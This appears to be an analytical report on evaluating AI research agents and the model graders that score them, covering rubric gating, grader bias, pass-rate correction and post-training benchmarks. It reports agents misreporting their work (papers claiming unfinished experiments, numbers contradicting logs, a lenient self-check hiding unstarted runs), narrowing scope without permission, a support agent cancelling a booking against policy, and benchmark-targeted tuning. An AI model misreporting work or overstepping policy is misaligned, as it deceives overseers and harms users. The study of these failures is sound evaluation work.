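| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
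| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The last three columns count submissions out of 15. Most of the agents look identical in those columns but differ clearly in the share of items passed.

#### The integrity failures

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity. In 90 of them, the paper didn't match the code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and in 68, the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. A submission could have several of these faults.

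The team describes all 114 as not honest, which is too strong for some of them. Forgetting to update the paper after revising the code is a serious error, but a person who did it might only have been careless. Claims of work that never happened are harder to excuse, and they appear in half of all submissions. Six of the nine agents failed about a third or more of the integrity items, and none of their submissions reached even the 90% threshold, so the problem was not mostly single failures in otherwise good records.

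The logs show how an agent can make a false claim with no sign that it meant to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but the script that launched its experiments included only one size. It built its completion check from that script, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this check in later reviews. The team read the logs of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58.

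#### The other two conditions

Much of the trouble with completeness came from required files or records, which were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. It is reasonable to penalise a missing log, because nobody can verify the results without one, but its absence is weak evidence of whether the agent had good scientific ideas.

The grader recorded a missed scientific target in 83 of the 135 submissions. It more often recorded unmet requirements on methods (120) and weak analysis or explanation (104). The result is therefore better evidence that agents didn't carry out and document a study to the required standard than that they never reached the scientists' numerical goals.

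The same leading model does much better on a science benchmark with fixed success criteria. Terminal-Bench has 70 scientific tasks contributed by researchers, and its reviewers confirm that each can be verified objectively. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page shows GPT-6 Astra solving 68.1% of them. The two benchmarks also differ in the length of the work and in how many requirements an agent must meet at once, so the gap between 68.1% and zero doesn't measure how much harder open-ended research is.

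### How the combining rule changes the result

Suppose a rubric has 40 items and a submission deserves to pass them all. The grader is right 98% of the time on each item, and its errors are independent. Under strict grading, the submission passes only if the grader makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.98⁴⁰, about 45%. A 90% threshold allows four wrongly failed items, so the same submission passes more than 99% of the time.

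Longer rubrics make the difference larger:

| Number of items | Perfect work passes a strict gate | Perfect work passes a 90% gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 13% | Over 99% |

Adding sensible questions to a rubric can therefore make a strict grade less reliable, even if the grader answers each one as accurately as before.

The lenient 90% rule has the opposite weakness, in that it rarely fails good work but often passes work with a few faults. If one of the 40 items truly fails, the strict rule wrongly passes the submission less than 1% of the time, while the 90% rule passes it about 99% of the time. Passing it may be fine if the failure is a poorly labelled chart, but not if the agent invented its main result. A sensible rubric could use both rules, making a handful of items compulsory and averaging the rest.

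Grading each item several times helps if the errors are random. With four gradings, as in *Into the Unknown*, a good item fails only if the grader gets it wrong at least twice. If each grading has a 2% chance of error, this happens about 0.23% of the time, and the chance that a perfect 40-item submission passes a strict gate rises from 45% to about 91%.

Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the zeros in the main table. Even GPT-6 Astra's submissions failed 16% of the research items, and other agents failed far more. The study doesn't report how many submissions met all three conditions at the 90% level, but no agent can have more than its lowest count in the table's three 90% columns. The maximum is four for GPT-6 Astra, three for Opus 5.5, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the others. Under a 90% rule, then, at most eight of the 135 submissions would have passed, compared with none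 in the headline result.

The strict rule matters most for GPT-6 Astra's integrity score. The agent passed 98% of the integrity items but failed the integrity condition on four of its 15 submissions. Two of those four passed at the 90% threshold. A few grader errors or a few real lapses by the agent could have caused some of the failures.

#### Grading the same work again

To see how stable its grades were, the team had two model graders each mark the same 52 submissions four times. It counted how often all four gradings agreed:

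| All four gradings agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each research item | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Each integrity item | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the submission passes on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| The submission's overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual items but much less consistent on whole submissions. Under a strict rule, where a submission must pass every item, changing the grade on one item reverses the verdict if the submission passed all the others, but has no effect if it также failed ten others. The team suggests that more of Opus 5.5's disagreements fell on items that decided the verdict.

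Opus 5.5 looked more reliable on item-level agreement alone, but the team chose GPT-6 Astra because the team's headline result depends on whole submissions. GPT-6 Astra also agreed with itself every time on whether a submission passed both integrity and completeness, but it never passed any of the 52 submissions on both, so the perfect agreement shows only that it was consistently negative.

That choice meant that GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions, which ranked highest. Model graders can favour work from their own model, so its lead over the other agents is less certain than the finding that all nine failed.

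### Checking the rubric against the scientists

Consistent grades can still be wrong, so the team also asked the scientists to read some of the papers. For each direction, the original paper's author received three follow-up papers, written by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order and without the models' names. The scientists said whether each paper met the direction's goal, what its major weaknesses were, and whether it came close to their own paper in quality or impact.

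The team split the answers into separate criticisms. It then asked whether any rubric item addressed each criticism and, if so, whether the model grader's verdict agreed with the scientist's. The percentages here are averages across papers:

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Grader agrees, where addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
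| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near the original in quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

Agreement is lower on questions less closely related to the rubric's items. The figures for quality also overstate the system's performance, because the last column leaves out criticisms that the rubric missed. Of the scientists' 73 criticisms about quality and impact, the rubric covered 55 and the grader agreed on 35 of those, so the system reproduced fewer than half.

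In one disagreement, about a follow-up on modelling the forces between atoms, the scientist objected that the paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, and the grader gave both high marks because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist didn't dispute that the paper made these comparisons, but none of them explained why the method took the form it did. To judge whether new work builds on earlier work, a grader has to follow the paper's argument as well as find the citations.

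#### Whether the scientists accepted anything

The full agreement on the first question is weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy if all 41 verdicts were failures, and the study doesn't report whether any was a success. No submission from the three models met the strict sufficiency condition, so if the grader always agreed with the scientists, the scientists probably rejected every submission too.

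In that case the comparison doesn't measure sensitivity, which is also true of the comparison with the AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations. To find out whether good research scores well on this rubric, the team would need to score some examples of it.

The other two rows have a related limitation. They only measure whether the grader found the faults that the scientists found. They can't show how often the grader flagged something that the scientists considered fine, so a grader that was far too harsh could do well on this test.

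The scientists also received only the papers and an answer sheet, and none of the three questions was about integrity. The evidence that 114 submissions failed on integrity therefore comes mainly from the model grader, with some support from the team's reading of the logs.

### Whether a rubric turns research into a specified task

Once a scientist has written down what a study must achieve, the agent no longer has to work that out. *Into the Unknown* goes further than PaperBench because it gives the agent all the conditions in advance, so a scientist has already made many of the choices that the shadow evaluations left to the agent.

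The tasks are still partly open-ended, because the agent has to devise the method and about half of the directions are exploratory, with no single metric to improve. An agent asked to find where a theory fails, for example, has to decide which experiments would show it. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a scientist's idea, which is harder than following a fixed procedure but easier than finding a worthwhile idea.

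SciAgentArena's *A Living Benchmark for AI Agents in Science*, which covers about 200 tasks, found that agents contribute effectively to data analysis when the task's structure and evaluation criteria are clear, but struggle to sustain exploration they direct themselves. If clear criteria also help here, the zeros are more striking, because the agents failed even though they were given the list of conditions. A high score from a future agent would also be weaker evidence that it could do research without such a list.

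The team answers the objection by saying that the rubrics check necessary conditions and leave scientific merit to expert reviewers. This fits the results of its own expert check. A paper that fails a necessary condition therefore isn't good enough, but one that passes them all might still be dull or unimportant.

That argument works only if the conditions are necessary, and the scientists' edits give some reason to doubt that they are. The scientists made 112 changes to Claude Opus 5's drafts. One draft demanded counts of three kinds of quantum gate, although the required software builds its circuits from a different set. Another scientist changed an item to accept a paragraph on computing costs instead of a subsection. Most readers would welcome that paragraph, but a good paper could probably omit it. Under strict grading, that omission could make a submission invalid.

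In another edit, for a direction that aimed to reduce the number of calculations needed to train a chemistry model, a scientist set a fivefold reduction as full success. The scientist wanted a twofold or threefold reduction to get partial credit instead of being treated as a failure. The main table doesn't show partial credit because an item passes only with the highest rating.

Conditions fixed in advance also leave little room for a change of plan. The team found that agents narrowed their experiments without permission in 21 of the 64 runs it examined, but acknowledges that such changes can be reasonable in research. If a scientist discovered halfway through that the original question was misconceived, they might write a better paper about something else, but that paper would fail this rubric.

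The study didn't include follow-ups written by people. Giving some to the same graders would test the conditions directly. PaperBench did recruit people with doctoral training in machine learning. On three of its papers, their best attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for o1. Those people were short of time, but their scores show that competent work can fall far below 100% on a detailed rubric. If experienced scientists also failed the strict gates in *Into the Unknown*, the zeros would reflect the rubric as well as the agents.

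## Model graders

PaperBench and *Into the Unknown* used models to apply their rubrics. The simplest model grader is a single call to a language model, which receives a block of text and returns a grade. An agent grader can also open files and run code before it returns a grade.

### One grading call

Suppose an agent has summarised a long meeting on one page. A grading prompt of the kind that Dev and colleagues tested has four main parts: an instruction that explains the grading task, a scale that describes each possible score, the agent's task (here including the meeting transcript), and the summary itself. The first two are the same for every summary. On the scale, a 5 might require every decision and the name of the person responsible for it, while a 3 might allow one missing decision. The model returns a number in a fixed format that a program can record, often with a short justification.

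Some prompts also contain a reference, such as a summary that deserves a 5. This makes omissions easier to spot, but the grader may then mark down a good summary that is organised differently.

Evaluators often add instructions to a model grader's prompt to prevent known grading mistakes. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a model score each step of an agent's work on four qualities. The prompt includes a warning that the four scores should rarely be the same, so that the model doesn't base them all on one overall impression.

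A single-call grader can use only the information in its prompt and what it learned in training. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a model that checked an agent's actions before the agent changed a customer's order. To keep the prompt short, the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status came at character 950, so it was missing from the prompt. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because nothing in the prompt confirmed the status.

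### Five ways to write the prompt

Dev and colleagues tested whether any of four more elaborate methods improves on one plain rubric. The first split the criteria into a tree. In the second, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail before grading. In the third, the grader checked one required item per call and a program added up the passes. The fourth used DSPy, software that tries variations of a prompt and keeps those with the smallest errors on artificial examples.

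Here is the average gap between GPT-4.1's grades and the experts' grades, as a percentage of the scoring scale:

| Method | School essays | Biology answers | Logs of agents ordering DNA | Responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| One call per item | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Tree of criteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
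| Prompt tuned by DSPy | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The plain rubric was well ahead on the agent logs and the harmful requests, but several methods did about equally well on the essays and biology answers. Its lead of 9 to 25 percentage points was over the baseline graders, an older model trained for grading and the small GPT-4.1 nano, not over the other four methods.

The agent logs also show that an average error needs a baseline. With the DSPy prompt, four different models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, most likely because they gave nearly every log the same grade. If so, their average error was less than a fifth of the scale even though they could no longer tell good logs from bad.

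The team also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology answers. The model's average error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though chance could easily explain the biology difference. This supports using a model instead of non-expert graders, but the study doesn't show that a model can replace experts. The team left out reasoning models, so its figures may understate what newer graders can do.

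### Graders that open the files

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a single-call grader can lack. One is the state of things outside the text, such as what a program does when it runs or which files the agent left behind. The other is outside knowledge, such as whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for.

An agent grader looks for this evidence before deciding. If a script is required to save an image with hidden text in a particular folder, the grader can list the project's files, find the script, run it and open the image. It can then choose what to check next based on what it found. This lets it catch problems that someone reading only the final report would miss, such as a missing output file, code that crashes, or a number in the report that contradicts the log. The grader in *Into the Unknown* often caught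 such problems.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2025) measured how much this access helps. Three coding agents attempted 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three experts marked each requirement as met or unmet, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. For one of the agents, OpenHands, a grader that could only answer questions about the requirements agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% when the grader also had a map of the project, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the files relevant to each requirement.

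Nearly all the agent grader's improvement came from accepting more of the requirements that OpenHands had met. The study's totals imply that it accepted about 89% of them, while a separate single-call grader accepted only about 17%. Both rejected more than 90% of the unmet requirements. Each cost roughly $30 in model fees for the whole benchmark, because the single-call grader could not choose what to read. The agent grader took two hours, compared with 11 minutes for the single-call grader.

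Adding components to the grader didn't always help. When the team gave it a memory of its earlier verdicts, one wrong verdict could lead to others. The study also tested only coding agents that ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, and produced projects of a few hundred lines. A survey by You, Cai and colleagues covers newer agent graders and finds that their gains over single-call graders are uneven, although the comparison uses benchmarks that mostly test preferences between answers.

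An agent grader can also rely too heavily on the records it opens. A grader that relied on Claude Fable 5's faulty completion check in *Into the Unknown* would have missed the experiments that never started. It would have had to compare the check with the original plan to catch the error.

### Narrow checks and judgments of merit

Model graders can do very well when the questions are specific. In one ClawTrack task, an agent has to reconcile a month's sales across three files. For the file-reading step, the rubric gives high marks for efficiency if the agent reads all three at once. For a later step, it gives high marks for use of information if the agent's code uses the files' column names. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each step against such descriptions.

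Wu and colleagues had three experts score 50 steps on the same four qualities as the model. Cohen's kappa between the model and the experts' average was 0.85, close to the 0.87 among the experts. Agreement was lowest, at 0.83, on whether the agent had verified its results, where a grader has to decide how much checking is enough. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging for checks of this kind.

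Even an accurate grade for how an agent worked is only a limited guide to whether it succeeded. The correlation between ClawTrack's process and result scores was 0.47. One agent spent eight steps on irrelevant searches before finding the right answer, and it received a perfect score for the result but 0.38 for the process.

A model grader's agreement with experts can also vary greatly between questions about the same work. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had an agent grader compare pairs of evaluation programs that AI systems had written. Across 40 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three experts 97.5% of the time on whose metrics were more relevant, but only 50% on whose plan was better.

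The grader also matched the experts' overall winner in 39 of the 40 pairs. But the experts preferred one system in 79.5% of their comparisons, so a grader that always chose that system would also have done well. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low agreement on plans to the subjectivity of the question, yet the experts agreed with one another almost perfectly (kappa of 0.92). If that figure holds for plan quality too, the experts shared a standard that the grader failed to apply.

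#### The tau2-bench study

Im tested graders on tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The benchmark includes a program that compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Im could therefore use its results to check the kind of grader that companies use when they have no answer key.

GPT-4.1 mini read 2,160 transcripts, including the agents' actions, and decided whether each agent had succeeded. When called twice on the same transcript, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the program's verdict on only 56.2% of the transcripts. Most of the disagreement came from the grader passing 929 of the 1,007 transcripts that the program failed.

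The grader makes mistakes too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations themselves. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the grader agreed with them 58% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. A grader that passed every conversation would have agreed with them 57% of the time.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change it should not have. In one, it cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the conversation still ended politely. The grader passed all 11, even when its prompt included the policy. A much simpler rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the database changed with whether it should have, although someone has to decide in advance whether each task should change it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, matched the human labels 74% of the time without the policy, but still passed six of the 11.

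#### Why agreement doesn't carry over

For a narrow check, such as whether the agent read a particular file, a model grader has to look at only one place in the record. To judge merit, it must decide for itself what matters, and much of the evidence is outside the work. The grader may need information about what earlier researchers tried or what a better experiment would have looked like.

A grader can also answer narrow questions correctly but misjudge the work as a whole. Suppose an agent runs ten experiments as planned and reports them honestly, but a flaw in its test data makes all ten meaningless. A grader could correctly confirm both points for every experiment and still accept a worthless paper.

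Some overall judgments are easier than others. GPT-4.1 came reasonably close to the experts' overall scores for school essays, but teachers have long experience of grading them and an established scale. Nothing comparable exists for a new research question. Stronger models may narrow the gap, as Sol did on tau2-bench. But until someone tests a grader on merit, a high kappa on narrow checks is poor evidence that it can judge merit.

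### Position bias

A grader that compares two outputs may favour the one in a particular position, regardless of content. Im credits Zheng and colleagues (2023), among others, with documenting this position bias and graders' preference for their own outputs. Norman and colleagues reversed the order of the answers and found a 19-point position bias in one small model but almost none in several stronger ones.

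Swapping the order stops either agent from gaining an unfair advantage, but it doesn't make the grader more perceptive. Suppose a grader picks the better output 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, it will:

- pick the better output both times in 54% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6);
- pick the worse output both times in 4% (0.1 × 0.4);
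- reverse its verdict in the other 42%.

If an evaluator has the grader compare each pair in both orders and treats reversed verdicts as ties, 58% of pairs get a decision, and about 93% of those decisions are right. This doubles the number of calls and produces many ties. A grader that always picked the first output would produce only ties.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour output from its own model or model family. It is harder to detect than position bias, because output from the grader's own family may deserve the highest scores. To check this, evaluators need a reference, such as expert grades of the same outputs.

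Suppose a grader accepts 80% of the work from its own model family and 60% of the work from other models, while experts accept 70% and 60% of the same work. The grader's acceptance rate is 10 points too high for its own family and correct for other models, so its self-preference is 10 points. If it had accepted 70% of the other models' work, its rate would have been 10 points too high for both groups, which is leniency rather than self-preference.

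Neither ClawTrack nor the tau2-bench study makes this comparison. In ClawTrack, Claude Opus 4.8 grades the work of 21 models, including its own, and it also helped write the rubrics. Wu and colleagues had three other models regrade the same work and found an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of graders. They conclude that the rubrics, not the graders' biases, determine the scores.

A correlation between graders' scores can't rule out self-preference, because a grader could add a few points to every Claude model's score and still rank most pieces of work much as the other graders do. In Im's study, OpenAI made all the graders and agents, so self-preference could explain some of the graders' leniency.

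Adding graders from other model families reduces the effect of self-preference. If one of three graders scores an agent 10 points too high and the other two are unbiased, the average is about 3 points too high. Under a majority vote, the biased grader changes the result only when the other two disagree.

A mixed panel helps much less with mistakes that its members share. Three graders that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Graders could easily share a preference for length or a confident style. Graders from the same model family may share more errors than other graders do. In ClawTrack, two Gemini models had a correlation of 0.87, compared with an average of about 0.80 for the other pairs.

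Evaluators could keep models from an agent's own family off the panel that grades it, but different agents would then have different graders, and one panel might be stricter than another. To compare the agents fairly, evaluators would have to measure each grader's strictness on a common set of outputs.

### Correcting a pass rate

Evaluators can estimate how much of the work is actually good if they know the grader's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it accepts) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it rejects).

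Let *p* be the true pass rate. The outputs that the grader accepts are a mixture of good ones and bad ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

observed rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

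Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts half of an agent's outputs. The true pass rate is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%. Counting out 300 outputs confirms it:

| | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

METR's correction for inconsistent maintainers is the special case in which sensitivity is 0.68 and specificity is 1.

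The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. In the example, a specificity of 0.6 would give a true pass rate of 20%, and 0.8 would give 43%. Measuring specificity to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 80 outputs that experts have labelled as bad.

The correction becomes useless as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Im's results imply that GPT-4.1 mini had a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.08 in judging whether the agent had handled the task correctly. A one-point error in its observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by about 22 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, the figures were roughly 0.77 and 0.70, and the same error would move the corrected rate by about two points. Sol's corrected pass rate is therefore far more useful, even though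 Sol accepted fewer of the good conversations.

The error rates must also come from work similar to the work being graded. Zhuge and colleagues' totals imply that their single-call grader had a sensitivity of about 58% for an agent called MetaGPT but only 17% for OpenHands, on the same tasks. The grader judged that OpenHands had met 11% of the requirements. Correcting that figure with the error rates from MetaGPT's work lowers it to 6%, which is even further from the experts' figure of 43%.

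### Validating a grader without good examples

Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires good outputs, and agents may not have produced any on the hardest open-ended tasks. In that case, a grader that rejects everything agrees perfectly with the experts, but its sensitivity is unknown, as it is for the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations.

Im's study shows how misleading this can be. With the airline's or shop's policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and 51 of the 53 in which the agent had made any wrong decision about changing the database. On those conversations alone, it would have looked like an excellent grader. But it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered correct in every respect, so its sensitivity on fully correct work was only 27%. Without the policy, it had failed 11 of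 those 55.

A grader like that could also hide progress. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are now good, and the grader rejects all bad work but accepts only 10% of good work. It will accept 1% of outputs, so there is about a 60% chance that it will accept none of the next 50. If it accepted 90% of good work, that chance would be under 1%. Evaluators who see 50 rejections therefore can't tell whether the agent is still failing unless they know the grader's sensitivity, the share of good work it accepts.

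Evaluators can look for good examples elsewhere. They can use human work that experts have already accepted, as in METR's maintainer study, but a grader may treat it differently from equally good work by an agent. They can also use outputs from easier tasks, though good ones may be easier to recognise. A more expensive option is to have experts repair a failed attempt until they would accept it, then give the grader both versions. The two would be similar in subject and style, so a grader that accepted only the repaired version would probably be responding to the repairs.

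A handful of examples isn't enough to measure a grader's sensitivity, the share of good outputs it accepts. A grader that accepts ten good outputs out of ten could still have a sensitivity as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it accepts 30 out of 30, the lower limit is about 90%.

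## Continuous improvement scores

A continuous improvement score has no pass mark, so an agent that has cut a program's running time from 400 seconds to 100 can try for 50, and then for 25.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

Seconds and percentage points have no meaningful average, so evaluators usually convert each result into a normalised score:

normalised score = (result − starting value) / (reference value − starting value)

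The starting value measures what the agent receives, and the reference value is often what a competent person achieved. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that beats it scores above 1. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, because the minus signs cancel.

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, uses scores of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues describe its purpose as comparing agents with human experts under time limits. The choice of limit can determine which of them scores higher. Suppose an agent reaches 0.6 in two hours and then stops improving, while a person reaches 0.2 in two hours and 1.0 in eight. The agent's score is three times the person's at two hours but 40% lower at eight.

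The choice of scale matters just as much. The formula above is linear, so it counts seconds saved. Taking the logarithm of every value first makes it count halvings instead. With a start of 400 seconds and a reference of 100:

| Result | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 50 seconds | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 25 seconds | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 12.5 seconds | 1.29 | 2.5 |

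The linear score can never exceed 1.33, because no program finishes in less than zero seconds. If an agent keeps halving the time, its linear score therefore levels off while its logarithmic score rises steadily.

The choice of scale can change which agent wins. Suppose agent A reaches 200 seconds on one such task and 12.5 on another, while agent B reaches 100 on both. B wins on the linear scale, averaging 1.00 to A's 0.98, but A wins on the logarithmic scale, averaging 1.5 to B's 1.0.

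The better scale depends on how the program is used. Someone who runs it once a day cares about the seconds saved, which a linear scale measures. A researcher who fills the available hardware with experiments can run twice as many each time the runtime halves, so the logarithmic scale suits them better.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each model it releases. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

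Here are the two models' results with the starting code at 0 and the human's 4x at 1:

| What the scale counts | 3x speed-up | 52x speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Running time saved | 0.89 | 1.31 |
| Halvings of running time | 0.79 | 2.85 |
| The speed multiple itself | 0.67 | 17 |

On every scale, the earlier model scores below the human reference and the later one, Mythos Preview, scores above it. But depending on the scale, Mythos Preview's lead could look modest or enormous, and extrapolating the trend would give very different forecasts.

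Anthropic warns against relying on the multiple, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It recommends comparing models with one another and with the human on the same task. That comparison is sound, but the human figure of 4x reflects at most one working day of effort, so it isn't a human limit. A specialist with a month might get much further.

The correctness checks give some assurance that the faster code still does its job. Anthropic gives no results on whether the skill carries over to other training code, and warns only against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. Code that engineers have already tuned for years would presumably have much less room for improvement.

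### PostTrainBench

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small raw model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one high-end graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. There were 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks.

The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Progress was quick: an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had reached only 9.9%.

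These averages give each benchmark a weight of 1 / (official version's score − raw model's score). That is the denominator of the normalised score, so the best agent's average normalised score is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 0.36. In other words, it closed about a third of the gap on average. The seven benchmarks contributed very unequally:

| Benchmark | Raw model | After the agent's training | Official version | Normalised score |
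|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (commands to other software) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 0.89 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 0.31 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 0.28 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 0.20 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 0.12 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 0.09 |

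BFCL and GPQA supply 60% of the total. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, so the 0.61 is mostly improvement from below chance to about chance. The raw models scored below chance because they often misformatted their answers. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach an average of around 30% fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

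These scores depend heavily on the starting value. The untrained models averaged 7.5% without examples and 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Measured from 18.1%, the best agent closed only about 15% of the gap. Its whole lead over the prompted models came from one benchmark, BFCL, and it was slightly behind on the other six combined. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because its models mostly had to answer without examples, but it shows how much of the improvement was possible without training.

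Agents reached 10–12% in the first hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Many agents stopped well before the limit even though a higher score was always possible, so the results partly measure persistence.

#### Whether the gains carry over

PostTrainBench can't show whether its gains extend beyond the target benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test questions, but agents could run the benchmark while they worked and choose among their models by the results. An agent's score also didn't fall if its model became worse at everything else. This matters when agents beat the official versions of models. For example, an agent training only for BFCL got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for the official version, which Google had trained to do many things.

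Two newer benchmarks test whether gains carry over to benchmarks the agent did not have during its work. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had agents try to improve three small models in five subject areas. It then took the saved version of each model that scored best on the benchmarks available during the work and tested it on others. The average change from the starting model was +2.3 points with Claude Code, +0.6 with Codex and −0.3 with an agent system called CheetahClaw. Scores rose in medicine and programming but fell in maths. For one combination of model and agent, gains on the two sets of benchmarks rose together, so carry-over is possible, but the average changes are small.

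*MMPostTrainBench* (2026) covers models that handle images, sound and video. It reports an average result for each agent on each task, and 25 of these 48 averages were below the untouched model's score. The best agent's average gain across the tasks was only 0.73 points. Tests in other media also showed that models had lost abilities their agents weren't trying to improve, and a score that covers only the target would miss those losses.

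### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studies a small version of that problem, in which a strong model is trained on labels from a weaker one. It tests how well the strong model can learn despite the mistakes in those labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, which is normalised so that 0 is the weak model's performance and 1 is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels.

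The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They shared findings and code, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Their work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000, and they reached a score of 0.97.

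The human comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and build on the tuned methods' code. These differences don't make the agents' result unimpressive, but they do mean that 0.23 isn't the best that people could do.

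Wen and colleagues went further than most similar studies in testing whether the result held on other tasks. They took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to judging maths answers and code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the human-tuned result. The other method recovered 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code.

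The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system. The team suspects that its trial setup was too simple. It also concludes that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models on which they were found.

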